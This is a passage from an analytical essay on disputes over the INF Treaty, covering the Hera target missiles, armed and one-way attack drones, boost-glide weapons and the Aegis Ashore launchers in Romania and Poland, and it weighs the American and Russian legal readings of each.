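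The United States could reply that a solo flight also tested the radars that tracked it. This might not be enough, because the condition includes the word "only", and checking the booster would still have been one purpose of the flight. On that strict reading, however, a party could assemble a new booster from old stages under paragraph 12 but never fly it to check that it worked. The negotiators are unlikely to have intended this, and a first flight that also tested something else seems to fit the purpose of the exemption. A solo flight with no other purpose would be hard to defend under the text.

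### Whether a dummy warhead counts

American officials also made a broader argument, reportedly telling Russia in 2001 that Hera was a research booster and not a weapon-delivery system. The Congressional Research Service supports this argument by noting that the target missiles never carried warheads, so nobody had flight-tested or deployed them to deliver weapons.

If this defence were sound, it would settle the matter, and the United States would not need to show that Hera met the conditions in paragraph 12.

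But the State Department's own 1988 analysis also counts flight tests with a "simulation" of a warhead. A realistic target needs a front end that looks like an enemy warhead on radar and falls like one, which in ordinary English is a simulated warhead. If it also counts as one under the treaty, a single flight makes every Hera a weapon-delivery vehicle under the type rule, even though none of them carried a real warhead.

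In an ordinary missile test, the dummy stands in for a weapon that the same missile will carry later. A target missile simulates an attack so that a defence can be tested. Its dummy represents somebody else's weapon, and the owner does not plan to replace it with a real one. Article VII covers missiles tested "for weapon delivery", and the 1988 notes that define a weapon likewise refer to missiles tested "to carry or be used as" one.

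But this answer depends on the owner's intentions, and the drafters had tried to avoid judging intentions by tying the definition to flight tests. An observer who sees a two-stage rocket fly 1,000 kilometres with a dummy warhead cannot tell from the flight whether the owner is practising an attack or a defence. The owner may also learn much the same about the rocket either way.

Neither government is known to have argued this point, though it may have come up in confidential talks. Khromov and the Russian officials whose complaints became public did not mention it, and it does not appear in the American replies. The argument would have been useful to Russia because it used an official American explanation of the treaty against the American defence.

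Even so, it would not have won the case by itself. According to the same analysis, paragraph 12 was included because a booster's range and "the payload that is tested" might otherwise make it count as a missile. The analysis cites experimental re-entry vehicles, which are casings for warheads, as one reason for the exemption. The drafters thus expected research boosters to carry things that resembled warheads, and protected them if they met the conditions. The claim that Hera never carried a warhead is therefore the weaker of the two American defences, and the case depends mainly on paragraph 12. The United States has the better argument under that paragraph about intercept tests, but the legality of any solo flights depends on facts that neither side has published.

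### Twenty years of complaints

The State Department's fact sheet dates Russia's first complaint to roughly 1999. Khromov wrote that such exchanges were normally confidential and that one side had apparently lost patience. In November 2000 Interfax reported that Russia had demanded that the United States stop the tests and destroy the remaining Heras. Interfax's sources warned that the United States could soon deploy "hundreds of such missiles".

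That fear was exaggerated, since Hera would have needed a warhead and a launcher fit for war. But paragraph 12 set no limit on the number of boosters, so the demand to destroy the stock addressed a real gap in the exemption.

On 28 February 2001 Lieutenant General Vyacheslav Romanov of the Russian general staff repeated the charge. According to RFE/RL's *Moscow Says U.S. Rocket Test Violates 1987 Accord* (2001), he recalled that Moscow had scrapped the Oka, or SS-23, at American insistence although its range was similar. The comparison may explain some of the Russian resentment, but it does not support the charge legally, because the treaty banned the SS-23 by name and nobody was using it as a research booster.

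The United States says it answered the complaint in detail in the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's joint body for compliance questions. Russia's Foreign Ministry publicly raised the complaint again in July 2014, after the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with the 9M729. The ministry's statement, quoted by the Arms Control Association, objected to targets with "characteristics similar to" those of banned missiles. Arms Control Today's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* reported that the ministry repeated the objection in June 2015.

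Moore thought that Russia had gone public only because the United States had. The timing in 2014 supports him, but the Interfax report and Khromov's article show that the dispute was already public 14 years earlier. He had a stronger case when he asked Russia to specify which characteristics it meant. Similarity to a banned missile is not a breach by itself, because paragraph 12 covers boosters that "might otherwise be considered" banned missiles. Vladimir Putin went further in December 2017 and called the targets "identical" to intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles, according to VOA's *Putin Claims U.S. Seeks to Break a Landmark Nuclear Treaty* (2017). Hera's design does not support this, since it was reportedly built from Minuteman stages and the treaty lists no missile built from them.

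Moore also argued that Russia had weakened its complaint by accepting five converted silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, which he described as launchers for targets, when it negotiated New START. But New START's exception is for silos converted to hold interceptors. Paragraph 12 of the INF Treaty also requires launchers to be above ground, so it would not have allowed intermediate-range boosters in silos anyway. Russia's acceptance of the silos therefore has little bearing on Hera.

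At a congressional hearing in December 2014, Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, repeated that the treaty allowed the use of older booster stages as targets. The commission met in November 2016 and again in December 2017 without resolving the disagreement. Neither government had to accept the other's reading, and there was no court to decide between them. Clarifying paragraph 12 would have required an amendment. Russia also could not check the disputed facts itself, because the treaty barred inspectors from the research sites where the boosters were launched.

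The United States might have avoided the dispute by launching its targets from aircraft or ships, which the treaty allowed. Khromov had suggested using aircraft, computer modelling or missiles with a range of less than 500 kilometres, and supposed the Americans had found these options more complicated and expensive. The Army had considered launching targets from platforms at sea. In October 2002 the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the US missile-defence programme, assessed the environmental effects of an air-launched target for tests of long-range defences. In December 2009 a target dropped from an aircraft failed to ignite and fell into the ocean, ending the test.

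Giving up ground-launched targets would have removed the Russian complaint, but the United States had little reason to do so while it believed the launches were legal. After 2014, giving them up would also have looked like admitting a violation while Washington was trying to keep attention on the Russian 9M729 missile. Russia could use its unsettled complaint to answer the American complaint about that missile.

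The argument over target missiles continued after the treaty ended. On 12 December 2019, four months later, the United States launched a prototype ground-launched ballistic missile from Vandenberg, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *U.S. Tests Second Medium-Range Missile*, report that some experts thought the missile used the Castor IVB, a rocket motor that had also powered targets and space launches. The team carried out the test within nine months of the contract, compared with the usual 24. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said that technology from target missiles had made the test possible and called this "direct proof" of Russia's old complaint.

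If the experts were right about the motor, the test supports the Russian concern that work on targets could help a country develop a weapon sooner, but it does not prove that the earlier target launches broke the treaty. Paragraph 12 allowed both countries to keep building and flying such boosters for research, and they still had the knowledge they gained when the ban ended.

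## Armed drones, attack drones and gliding weapons

Russia argued that armed drones such as the American Predator were ground-launched cruise missiles. The dispute over Hera was about whether a rocket that never carried a warhead could count as a weapon, but there was little doubt that armed drones carried weapons. A Predator can fire a guided missile at a truck, though it also has wheels and returns from its missions to fly again. Even so, the wording of the treaty gave Russia a better case than American officials admitted.

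### The definition applied to a Predator

Article II defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays in the air by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. The ban covers only cruise missiles that are launched from the ground, deliver weapons and have a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The table applies these conditions to the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, when they carry missiles.

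| Condition | Armed Predator or Reaper | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmanned | The crew sits on the ground and flies it by radio | Yes |
| Self-propelled | An engine drives a propeller | Yes |
| Vehicle | It travels and carries a load | Yes, unless "vehicle" here means only a missile |
| Lift over most of the flight path | Wings hold it up from take-off to landing | Yes |
| Ground-launched | It takes off from a runway | Probably, though the treaty does not define the term |
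| Weapon delivery | It carries and fires Hellfire missiles | Yes |
| Range of 500 to 5,500 km | See below | Predator yes, Reaper uncertain |

Range is stranger than it looks. Because the treaty counts a cruise missile's whole route, hours spent circling over one spot count in full. The National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014) describes the Pentagon's 1993 requirement for the drone that became the Predator. It had to fly 500 miles (800 kilometres) from its launch point and stay over the target for at least 24 hours. At a cruising speed of roughly 130 kilometres an hour, and with the trip home included, that comes to:

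800 km + (24 h × 130 km/h) + 800 km ≈ 4,700 km

The smaller drone's range is within the treaty's band. An unarmed Reaper can fly for about 27 hours, so even at 250 kilometres an hour it would cover about 6,750 kilometres, which is above the treaty's upper limit. Weapons shorten its endurance considerably, so its range depends on the load assumed for the "standard design mode". Read literally, the treaty banned the smaller drone and may have permitted the larger one, a result that nobody is likely to have intended.

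The word "vehicle" is also a problem for the American side. Article II calls a ballistic missile "a missile" with a certain trajectory, but it calls a cruise missile a "vehicle", which is a broader term. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (2021), a study whose sources stop in early 2012, notes that the State Department's article-by-article analysis equates the "vehicle" with a missile, and concludes that remotely piloted aircraft fall outside the definition. That conclusion also depends on showing that these aircraft are not missiles, and the treaty never defines "missile".

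### The American review of 2000

Long before Russia complained, American officials disagreed about whether the treaty covered armed drones. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*, the treaty prompted Congress to give the Pentagon's joint drone office authority over "nonlethal" drones only. The Pentagon bought the Predator in 1994 only for reconnaissance.

On 1 May 2000 General John Jumper, the head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, announced that he would arm the Predator drone. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, pilots had struggled to find and hit moving targets, and Jumper wanted a drone that could attack the targets it found. His staff chose the Hellfire, an Army anti-tank missile weighing 98 pounds (44 kilograms). Nobody was sure whether firing one would throw the light drone into a spin or scorch its wings. A committee of government lawyers also had to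 decide whether a Predator with Hellfires was a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty.

By September the State Department's general counsel had given an opinion that it was. Air Force e-mails published by the National Security Archive show the alarm this caused. One officer warned of a "serious setback" for the Predator and for plans to build unmanned combat aircraft. Jumper told the Air Force chief of staff that the opinion should not be allowed "to stand or to ripen". These objections concern the programme's future and don't show that the lawyers had misread the treaty.

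The Air Force had planned to start the trials on 17 November, with two low-altitude launches in the first phase, but suspended them during the legal review. "Right now the demonstration is on hold," Major General Michael Kostelnik, who ran the service's weapons centre, told the trade magazine Flight International. The magazine later reported that Pentagon lawyers had found no violation and that senior officials had let the tests go ahead.

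The formal clearance followed on 21 December, when Under Secretary of Defense Jacques Gansler signed the Department of Defense's *Compliance Certification of Predator Tests and the DARPA/USAF X-45A* (2000). The X-45A was an experimental jet, the first American drone whose designers meant it to carry weapons from the start. Three compliance groups had reviewed both programmes: one for the INF Treaty, one for START and one for the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). They found the plans consistent with all three treaties. Gansler certified the test plans as the Air Force had described them, which is narrower than a ruling that armed drones were legal in general. The memorandum adds that changes such as "plans to locate UCAVs in Europe" would need another review. (UCAV stands for unmanned combat air vehicle.)

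The caveat about Europe probably concerned the CFE Treaty, which limited the number of combat aircraft between the Atlantic and the Urals. The INF ban applied everywhere, so moving a Predator from Nevada to Germany could not have changed its status under that treaty. If this guess is right, at least some of the lawyers were considering whether an armed drone was a combat aircraft. The department attached its legal rationale to the memorandum but redacted it before releasing the document.

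The one second-hand account of the reasoning comes from the journalist Richard Whittle, who obtained the documents. He reports that the groups decided after Richard Clarke of the National Security Council staff stepped in. Clarke, who had been a senior State Department official when the two governments negotiated the treaty, pointed out that a cruise missile by definition had a warhead and the Predator had none. The Predator was only a platform, with landing gear, and was meant to return to base.

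Clarke's remark about warheads does not match the treaty. Article II does not mention warheads, and the 1988 notes on weapon delivery cover a missile that can "carry or be used as" a weapon. A Predator with two Hellfire missiles under its wings plainly carries weapons. Clarke's other point, that the Predator comes back, is much stronger, and it became the centre of the official American position.

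### Russia's complaint and the American reply

Russia made public its complaints about drones and target missiles in the summer of 2014. In its statement, which Arms Control Wonk quotes, the Foreign Ministry said that American armed drones "evidently are covered by the definition of ground-launched cruise missiles". The ministry did not name any particular drone in the statement.

In December of that year Brian McKeon, the Pentagon official who also defended the target missiles, answered in testimony to Congress that drones were "two-way, reusable systems", not missiles, and that the treaty did not restrict them. The Congressional Research Service quotes him and adds some arguments of its own.

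Neither "two-way" nor "reusable" appears in the treaty's definitions or in Article VII, so McKeon was relying on what he thought the word "missile" implied.

There is a respectable argument that the treaty's definition excludes armed drones designed to return and land. Under the usual rules of interpretation, words in a treaty take their ordinary meaning in context, and in 1987 hardly anyone would have called an aircraft that lands on a runway a missile. The context supports this reading, because Article VII measures a cruise missile's range "from the point of launch to the point of impact", and a Predator that completes its mission has no point of impact. The drafters took that phrase from SALT II and probably gave it little thought, but it shows that they were picturing a weapon that ends its flight by hitting something.

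The negotiators could have foreseen armed drones. In December 1971 the US Air Force had fired a Maverick missile from a modified Firebee target drone, and the US Navy had operated a drone helicopter that could carry torpedoes and nuclear depth bombs. Both efforts had ended long before the negotiations. The most likely reason the negotiators did not raise the subject is that neither side had such a weapon in service.

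A second point in the American favour is that a Predator has no launcher. The treaty bans and counts the launchers that fire cruise missiles from the ground, but a Predator takes off from a runway on its own wheels. However, this defence would also protect any cruise missile built to take off that way, and it would not cover some drones that return. The Russian Tu-300, for example, is a jet drone that takes off with the help of a rocket and then returns. The National Institute for Public Policy says that Russia had tested it for weapon delivery, and that the United States never objected to it in its compliance reports.

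The Congressional Research Service also argues that a drone is a platform that carries weapons, not a weapon itself. Most people would describe a Reaper this way. But an SS-20 was also, in a sense, a platform that carried three warheads and released them, and under the 1988 notes carrying a weapon is sufficient. The platform argument works only if one already accepts that the drone is an aircraft. In that case the Hellfire is an air-launched missile, which the treaty does not cover.

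The weakest argument that armed drones were legal under the treaty is that a drone with a pilot on the ground is not "unmanned". The Pentagon's certification called the X-45A an "Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle". If remote control made a vehicle manned, either country could have legalised a ground-launched Tomahawk by adding a radio link. Even the National Institute for Public Policy, which thinks American drones were legal, says that remote control would not exempt a one-way cruise missile from the ban.

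Thomas Moore, the former Senate staff member who also wrote about the target missiles, gave a different reply in 2014. He said Moscow had offered no evidence that anyone had tested or deployed drones "for weapon-delivery". But armed Predators had been killing people for more than twelve years by then, and the Pentagon's 2000 memorandum refers to "weapons delivery tests from the Predator".

The two countries' conduct before 2014 is better evidence than most of this. The National Institute for Public Policy points out that in August 2010 the Russian Foreign Ministry published a list of alleged American arms control violations that did not include drones. Russia was also developing its own combat drone, the Skat. The institute infers that Russia shared the American view. The complaint four years later showed that this inference goes too far, but the omission is still significant because the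 United States had been openly firing missiles from drones for nine years.

On balance, the American reading is better because it fits the ordinary sense of "missile", the reference to impact and the early practice of both sides, but it is not the only reasonable one. The State Department's general counsel had read the treaty as Russia later did, even though that reading was then against American interests, so it is difficult to dismiss the Russian complaint as a pretext. The two sides could have settled the matter in an exchange of notes, like those of May 1988, with one sentence excluding vehicles built to return and land.

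### Attack drones that do not return

Such a sentence would not have covered one-way attack drones, which are small unmanned aircraft that carry an explosive charge and fly into their target. The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. It has a triangular wing, a piston engine and a warhead in the nose. A crew launches it from a rack, often on a truck, with a small booster rocket. Estimates of its range run from about 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres.

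Ukraine has drones that fly as far. In April 2024 it struck an industrial zone near Yelabuga in Tatarstan, where Russia makes the Geran. The zone is more than 1,100 kilometres from Ukrainian territory. Video of the attack appeared to show a two-seat light aircraft that Ukrainian engineers had converted to fly without a pilot and loaded with explosives. In October 2025 drones reached an oil refinery at Tyumen in Siberia, roughly 2,000 kilometres from the front.

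The converted light aircraft is a useful test, because it separates arguments that all point the same way for a Reaper.

| | Reaper | Geran-2 | Converted light aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returns and lands | Yes | No | No |
| Takes off without a launcher | Yes | No | Yes |
| Releases its weapons and survives | Yes | No | No |
| Legal on the American reading | Yes | No | Probably not |

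The Geran-2 meets every part of the treaty's definition, and none of the arguments used to defend the Predator applies to it. It is effectively a cruise missile, though slower and cheaper than a Tomahawk. In his reply to Russia, McKeon defended drones precisely because they were two-way and reusable, and the Geran-2 is neither. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, the treaty prohibits ground-launched unmanned aerodynamic vehicles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres if they fly one way.

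The light aircraft is a less obvious case, but on the American reading it is a missile because its one military flight ends in an impact. It has landing gear, and everyone would have called it an aeroplane before its conversion. It needs no launcher, so it would be legal if the lack of one were decisive. The return journey distinguishes the Reaper from the missiles the treaty was about, and the other American arguments supplement this point.

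General Atomics, the California company that made the Predator drone, first used the name for a one-way drone it designed in the 1980s. According to the National Security Archive, this was a satellite-guided "poor man's cruise missile" meant to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The company displayed it at an air show in 1988, the year the treaty entered into force, and then dropped the project. The treaty would have banned the drone if the company had built it with a range above 500 kilometres and test-flown it from the ground for the US military.

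If the treaty were still in force, it would bind both Russia and Ukraine, as successors to the Soviet obligations, and their long-range attack drones would violate it. So would the one-way attack drones that the United States modelled on the Shahed, which have a reported range of about 800 kilometres. US forces in the Middle East announced a squadron of them in December 2025.

The treaty's definition would easily have covered these weapons, but the ban would have been harder to verify. Ukraine's air force counted 810 drones and decoys in a single Russian attack on the night of 7 September 2025, nearly as many as the 846 missiles the United States destroyed under the whole treaty. Inspectors would have had to search for small airframes with ordinary engines, which a factory can make by the thousand. Their experience was with missile canisters and rocket stages, which could not leave a factory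 unnoticed.

The ability to return also does not reliably separate drones from missiles. Any drone that can fly home can instead fly one way and strike a target farther away. Some attack drones circle while they look for a target and can come back to land if they find none. The National Institute for Public Policy asks whether the makers designed the system for return missions, which again depends on intention. Outsiders can at least watch for landings in flight tests, and a drone that has never landed after one is hard to pass off as reusable.

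### Weapons that glide to their targets

Unlike attack drones, which fit the cruise missile definition, boost-glide weapons may fit neither definition in Article II. James Acton explains for the Carnegie Endowment that a large rocket launches such a weapon, as it would a ballistic missile, but on a flatter path that soon re-enters the atmosphere or never leaves it. The weapon then glides to its target without power. In one American design, the HTV-2, the rocket was to release the glider at about 500,000 feet (150 kilometres). The glider would then descend to about 150,000 feet (46 kilometres), where the air is just thick enough to hold it up at its speed.

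Very fast cruise missiles do not raise the same problem as gliders. Their engines run for the whole flight, as Acton notes in another Carnegie Endowment interview, so they would be cruise missiles under the treaty whatever their speed.

Both of the treaty's definitions depend on what a missile does over "most" of its flight path. The table divides a 3,700-kilometre flight in three ways, using distances invented for illustration.

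| Flight | Rocket burning | Coasting on a ballistic arc | Held up by lift, no engine | Under the treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High arc, then a short glide | 200 km | 2,300 km (62%) | 1,200 km (32%) | Ballistic missile |
| Short arc, then a long glide | 200 km | 500 km (14%) | 3,000 km (81%) | Disputed |
| Skipping in and out of the atmosphere | 200 km | 1,750 km (47%) | 1,750 km (47%) | Neither |

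The long glide is the typical case. It follows a ballistic arc for only 14 per cent of the way, so it is not a ballistic missile. Lift holds it up for 81 per cent, as the cruise missile definition requires, but that definition also requires the vehicle to be "self-propelled". The National Institute for Public Policy argues that a glider has no propulsion on board, so it is not a cruise missile either. Such a weapon would be legal at any range, provided that no test ever sent it along a mostly ballistic path. A single flight like the one in the first row would make it a ballistic missile.

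A lawyer for the other side could answer that the institute should consider the whole missile, including its rocket, and that the whole missile propels itself. Article II requires lift to sustain the vehicle over most of its path, but it doesn't require the engine to run that long. On this view, the weapon with the long glide is a cruise missile, and its range puts it under the ban. The argument is not far-fetched, because the treaty treats ballistic missiles as whole missiles, including their stages.

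The treaty's range rule, which has a cruise missile "flying until fuel exhaustion", is hard to apply to a gliding weapon. The rocket in the example uses up its fuel after 200 kilometres, and the weapon then travels another 3,500. A strict reading would give it a range of 200 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum. The rule also mentions the point of impact, so one could stretch it to cover the whole flight, but the drafters evidently had in mind a missile whose engine runs until the end of its flight. This makes the institute's reading somewhat stronger, although neither side ever had to defend its position in the treaty's joint commission.

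The definitions also do not specify whether "most" is measured by distance or by time. Drag slows a glider, so the glide takes up a larger share of the flight's time than of its distance. A flight that is 52 per cent ballistic by distance could be less than half ballistic by time, and the owner would prefer the measure that kept the weapon legal.

The United States flew a glider from land over a distance within the banned range. On 17 November 2011 the Army launched its Advanced Hypersonic Weapon from Kauai in Hawaii, and it hit its target at Kwajalein, about 2,300 miles (3,700 kilometres) away, according to the Army News Service's *Army tests Advanced Hypersonic Weapon over Pacific* (2011). Army Technology's *Advanced Hypersonic Weapon (AHW)* says that the test complied with the INF Treaty, but it is not a strong source on treaty law, because it also says that the test complied with START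 I, which had expired two years earlier.

The National Institute for Public Policy notes that the programme planned to use stages from retired strategic missiles for its test flights. The rocket was also testing an object other than itself, so the United States could have defended the launch under the exemption for research boosters, provided it met the other conditions of paragraph 12. That exemption would not have covered a deployed weapon, so the test does not show that the treaty allowed one.

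By 2018 the Army was planning weapons that it meant to deploy. In Breaking Defense's *Army Insists 1,000-Mile Missiles Won't Breach INF Treaty* (2018), an Army spokesman agreed that its future long-range weapons would fly at least 500 kilometres and said they could comply with the treaty, but did not explain how. Lynn Rusten, a former State Department arms control official, thought a hypersonic flight path might meet neither of the treaty's missile definitions, because the treaty "didn't anticipate hypersonics". She wanted the State Department and the National Security Council to review the question, not just the Pentagon. Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association expected Russia to allege a violation regardless of the treaty's wording, as it had with drones.

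Reif also told Breaking Defense that the treaty did not prohibit research and development on weapons that would violate it. That is true of design work and wind-tunnel testing, but Article VI forbade flight tests, so the Army would have needed an answer well before deploying anything.

Supporters of the legal reading also cite New START and its predecessor, which define ballistic and cruise missiles in nearly the same words as the INF Treaty. The Obama administration told the Senate in 2010 that gliders with conventional warheads would not count under New START. The National Institute for Public Policy thinks this "arguably strengthens" the same reading of the INF Treaty. The statement may well show what American officials believed the words to mean, but it could not bind Russia in its reading of the INF Treaty.

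Later drafters have given gliders their own definition. In a 2021 proposal for the United States and Russia to exchange data on naval missiles, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi define a boost-glide missile as one that delivers a weapon and spends most of its path in "unpowered flight", held up by aerodynamic lift. They add that small thrusters for turning the vehicle do not count as power, which stops an owner from claiming that its glider is something else. They keep the old requirement of self-propulsion for cruise missiles, so they evidently did not expect the old definition to cover gliders.

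This would catch the long glide in the table but not the skipping flight, in which lift sustains the weapon for less than half of the distance. Acton and colleagues keep the word "most", and any definition that depends on it can miss a weapon that splits its path evenly enough between different kinds of flight. It would be safer to cover every ground-launched missile that delivers a weapon over a banned distance, however it flies.

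Even that would leave room to argue about the word "missile". In 2018 General John Murray, who led the Army's modernisation, told Congress that a planned cannon could conceivably fire up to 1,000 nautical miles (1,852 kilometres). An ordinary shell follows a ballistic arc for nearly all of its flight, but the United States could have argued, as it did about drones, that a shell is not a missile in ordinary usage. The argument that exempted the Predator, a slow aircraft the drafters had no reason to fear, would then have exempted a cannon with about the range of a Pershing II.

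## Launchers: the dispute over Aegis Ashore

The INF Treaty banned the launchers of intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles along with the missiles themselves. Launchers are harder to classify than missiles because they have no range of their own and some can fire several kinds of missile. From 2014 the United States and Russia argued about one such launcher, the US Navy's Mk-41. The United States was putting a version of it on land at missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland.

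### A circular definition

Article II, in the text published by the Reagan Library, defines a GLCM launcher as either "a fixed launcher" or a mobile land vehicle that carries, raises and fires the missile, in both cases "for launching a GLCM". Article VII extends this definition to whole types of launcher. Under paragraph 7, if a party has tested one launcher for launching a GLCM, all launchers of that type count as tested for it. Under paragraph 8, if a launcher "has contained or launched" a particular type of GLCM, all launchers of its type count as launchers of that missile. Because of the word "contained", loading a GLCM into one launcher could bring every launcher of that type under the ban, even if the missile was never fired.

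The Congressional Research Service calls these definitions "somewhat circular". A missile is ground-launched if a ground launcher has fired it, and a launcher is a GLCM launcher if it has fired a ground-launched missile. The circularity did not matter for the BGM-109G, because the treaty named it.

The problem arises when a party moves ashore a naval launcher that could fire a Tomahawk but has never done so on land. The Tomahawk is not a GLCM, because nobody has used it from the ground, and the launcher is not a GLCM launcher, because it has never held or fired a GLCM, so both are legal. If the owner then fires one Tomahawk from it, the missile becomes a GLCM and the launcher becomes a GLCM launcher. Paragraph 8 extends the launcher's classification to every launcher of the same type.

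Paragraph 11, which exempts tests of naval missiles on land, partly resolves the circularity. It covers only a missile that is "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode", which implies that a missile meant for use from the ground is ground-launched even before its first flight. If the United States had loaded Tomahawks into a launcher in Romania, it could hardly have denied that it meant to use them from there, so on any sensible reading loading them would have breached the treaty.

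### The sites in Romania and Poland

Aegis is the radar and fire-control system on American cruisers and destroyers, and Aegis Ashore is the land version. According to the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*, each European site was to have a building like a ship's deckhouse, with a radar and command centre, and a separate launcher building with 24 SM-3 interceptors. The site at Deveselu in Romania became operational in May 2016, but the site at Redzikowo in Poland was unfinished when the treaty ended.

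The interceptors themselves were lawful under the exemption for interceptors in paragraph 3 of Article VII. Stephen Flanagan of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told VOA in 2016 that Russia argued the United States could turn the SM-3 into an offensive missile. But the SM-3 would have lost its exemption if it had been tested against a target on the ground.

The launcher was the more serious problem. The Mk-41, which the US Navy describes as a "multi-missile, multi-mission launcher", fires Tomahawks as well as interceptors on ships. A conventional Tomahawk could reach Moscow from Redzikowo in Poland, about 1,300 kilometres away, and might just reach it from Deveselu in Romania, about 1,600 kilometres away.

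Twenty-four Tomahawks would not have added much to the American force. A single large destroyer has four times as many launch tubes, and Russia knew exactly where the two sites were. But the treaty set its limit at zero, so even one Tomahawk at Deveselu would have violated it.

### Russia's case

General Valery Gerasimov, the head of the Russian armed forces, raised the Mk-41 with his American counterpart on 31 July 2014, according to a source quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Breaches INF Treaty, U.S. Says*. The next day the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the sea-based launcher could fire intermediate-range cruise missiles and that a land-based version would be "a gross violation". The United States had only just publicly accused Russia over the 9M729, so the complaint looks like retaliation. The Romanian site would not become operational for almost two years, which gave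 the United States time to make the land-based launcher visibly different from the sea-based one. It had not yet said in public whether it would modify the launcher.

The complaint soon became Russia's main one. In March 2017 the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called the Mk-41 the "focal point of the dispute" (TASS, *Russian diplomat says Moscow ready to discuss INF treaty compliance with Washington*, 2017). She said there was good reason to regard it as a cruise missile launcher.

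Russia's argument had some support in the text. Article II defines a GLCM launcher as one "for launching" a GLCM and doesn't require that it has launched one. The type rules, which begin with "if", set out what follows once a party has tested or loaded one launcher, but they don't state that an untested launcher is legal. A newly built truck launcher for the BGM-109G would surely have been a GLCM launcher, and Article VI banned producing such launchers. So the Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday’s US Missile Launch, Explained* goes too far in reading paragraph 7 to mean that a launcher has to conduct a ground launch before it can violate the treaty.

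This still does not prove Russia's conclusion, because the launcher must be for launching a GLCM. The Congressional Research Service makes the same objection, noting that the treaty does not refer to all intermediate-range cruise missiles. The Tomahawk was a naval missile, and in 2016 Flanagan told VOA that American officials had made clear there were none at the Romanian site. To show that the launchers in Romania were "for" GLCMs, Russia would have had to show that the United States intended to put Tomahawks in them.

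Article III identifies missiles by the designations their owners gave them, so the naval Tomahawk counted as a separate type from the BGM-109G, an almost identical missile that the treaty listed as a GLCM. Russia might have argued that the two were one type, and that every Mk-41 that had fired a Tomahawk at sea had therefore fired a missile of a banned type. That argument would also have outlawed the Tomahawks on American ships, which both countries had agreed to leave out of the treaty.

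### The two American replies

Brian McKeon, the Pentagon official who answered the complaints about drones and target missiles, also answered this one. He said Aegis Ashore "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser" but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to launch a land-attack missile. He added that nobody had tested it with a Tomahawk.

In December 2017 the State Department repeated that Aegis Ashore could fire only interceptors. It acknowledged that the land system used "some of the same structural components" as the Mk-41 on ships but said that it was "not the same launcher". The Russian Foreign Ministry had come close to conceding this in April, when it described the launcher in Romania as "similar to the universal Mk-41". The ministry's statement, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *INF Dispute Adds to U.S.-Russia Tensions* (2017), still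 called the deployment "undeniably a grave violation".

The American officials argued first that no Mk-41 had fired a GLCM, and second that the version in Romania could not fire a Tomahawk even if somebody loaded one.

The argument from history was enough to win the legal case, and Russia could partly check it, because satellites and radar can detect a cruise missile test. The argument also made it unimportant whether the two versions were the same type, since paragraph 8 applies to a type only after one launcher of that type has held or fired a banned missile.

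Showing compliance did not require the argument about capability, but that argument mattered more to Russia's security. Russian generals planning for a war would want to know what the launchers at Deveselu could fire at short notice, and they could not learn that from a clean test record.

### Why capability and test history gave opposite answers

A Mk-41 launcher on land was legal if judged by what it had launched there, but it looked illegal if judged by what it might launch, because ships had been firing Tomahawks from the same family of launchers for decades. For most weapons, the two standards eventually give the same result, because a country has to test a new missile before relying on it, and the test shows what the missile can do.

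The Mk-41 was an unusual case because the Navy had already lawfully tested the missile and the launcher at sea, and both worked. The United States would have had to adapt the equipment to a site on land, but even without a test launch there, it could have been reasonably confident that the two would work together. The flight-test ban, which in 1988 the State Department expected to expose any secret missile, would therefore have given Russia much less warning.

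A rule based on capability would also have had problems. A launcher of this kind is largely a set of tubes with an exhaust vent, and the missile comes with its own booster. If the treaty had banned every ground launcher that could be modified to fire an intermediate-range missile, the ban might have covered launchers for large air-defence missiles in both countries. The parties would have had to agree on how much modification to allow, and then inspect the launchers' electronics to enforce that limit.

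### What Russia could see

Earlier arms control agreements dealt with this situation, as the Congressional Research Service points out, by requiring similar systems with different purposes to have "functionally related, observable differences", meaning differences that an outsider can see and that affect what the equipment can do. For example, a tanker aircraft built on a bomber's airframe could be distinguished by its lack of a bomb bay. A different coat of paint would not qualify, because it would not stop the aircraft from dropping bombs.

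The INF Treaty did not require interceptor launchers to be "distinguishable" from GLCM launchers. Paragraph 11 did set that requirement for land-based stands used to test naval missiles. The drafters had thus seen that lawful and unlawful launchers might look alike, but they addressed the problem only at test sites. In 1987, nobody planned to put a ship's multi-purpose launcher on land permanently.

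The United States described functional differences, but most of them were not observable. Satellites cannot detect what software a launcher runs or whether a fire-control cabinet is missing inside a building. A tube too short for a Tomahawk would also have been too short for the SM-3 interceptor, which is about 6.5 metres long, compared with about 6.2 metres for a Tomahawk with its booster. The two missiles also have nearly the same diameter, so tube size could not have provided an observable difference.

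Russia also had no right to inspect the Deveselu site. According to the State Department's analysis, sent to the Senate by the White House, short-notice inspections of former missile sites were to end 13 years after the treaty entered into force. They had ended by mid-2001, long before the United States built anything at Deveselu. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that Russia had to rely on a promise unless the United States took some transparency measure.

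The Nation's *Is Russia Solely to Blame for Violations of the INF Treaty?* argued that Russia had further grounds for suspicion because the Aegis radar was too weak to be of much use against long-range missiles, and that Aegis Ashore might be a "preparatory violation". The treaty had no such category, although it did ban producing launchers for GLCMs. The radar's limits are also poor evidence of a hidden purpose. The United States said it had built the Romanian site to defend against Iran, and a radar that performs badly against intercontinental missiles may still be adequate against shorter-range ones.

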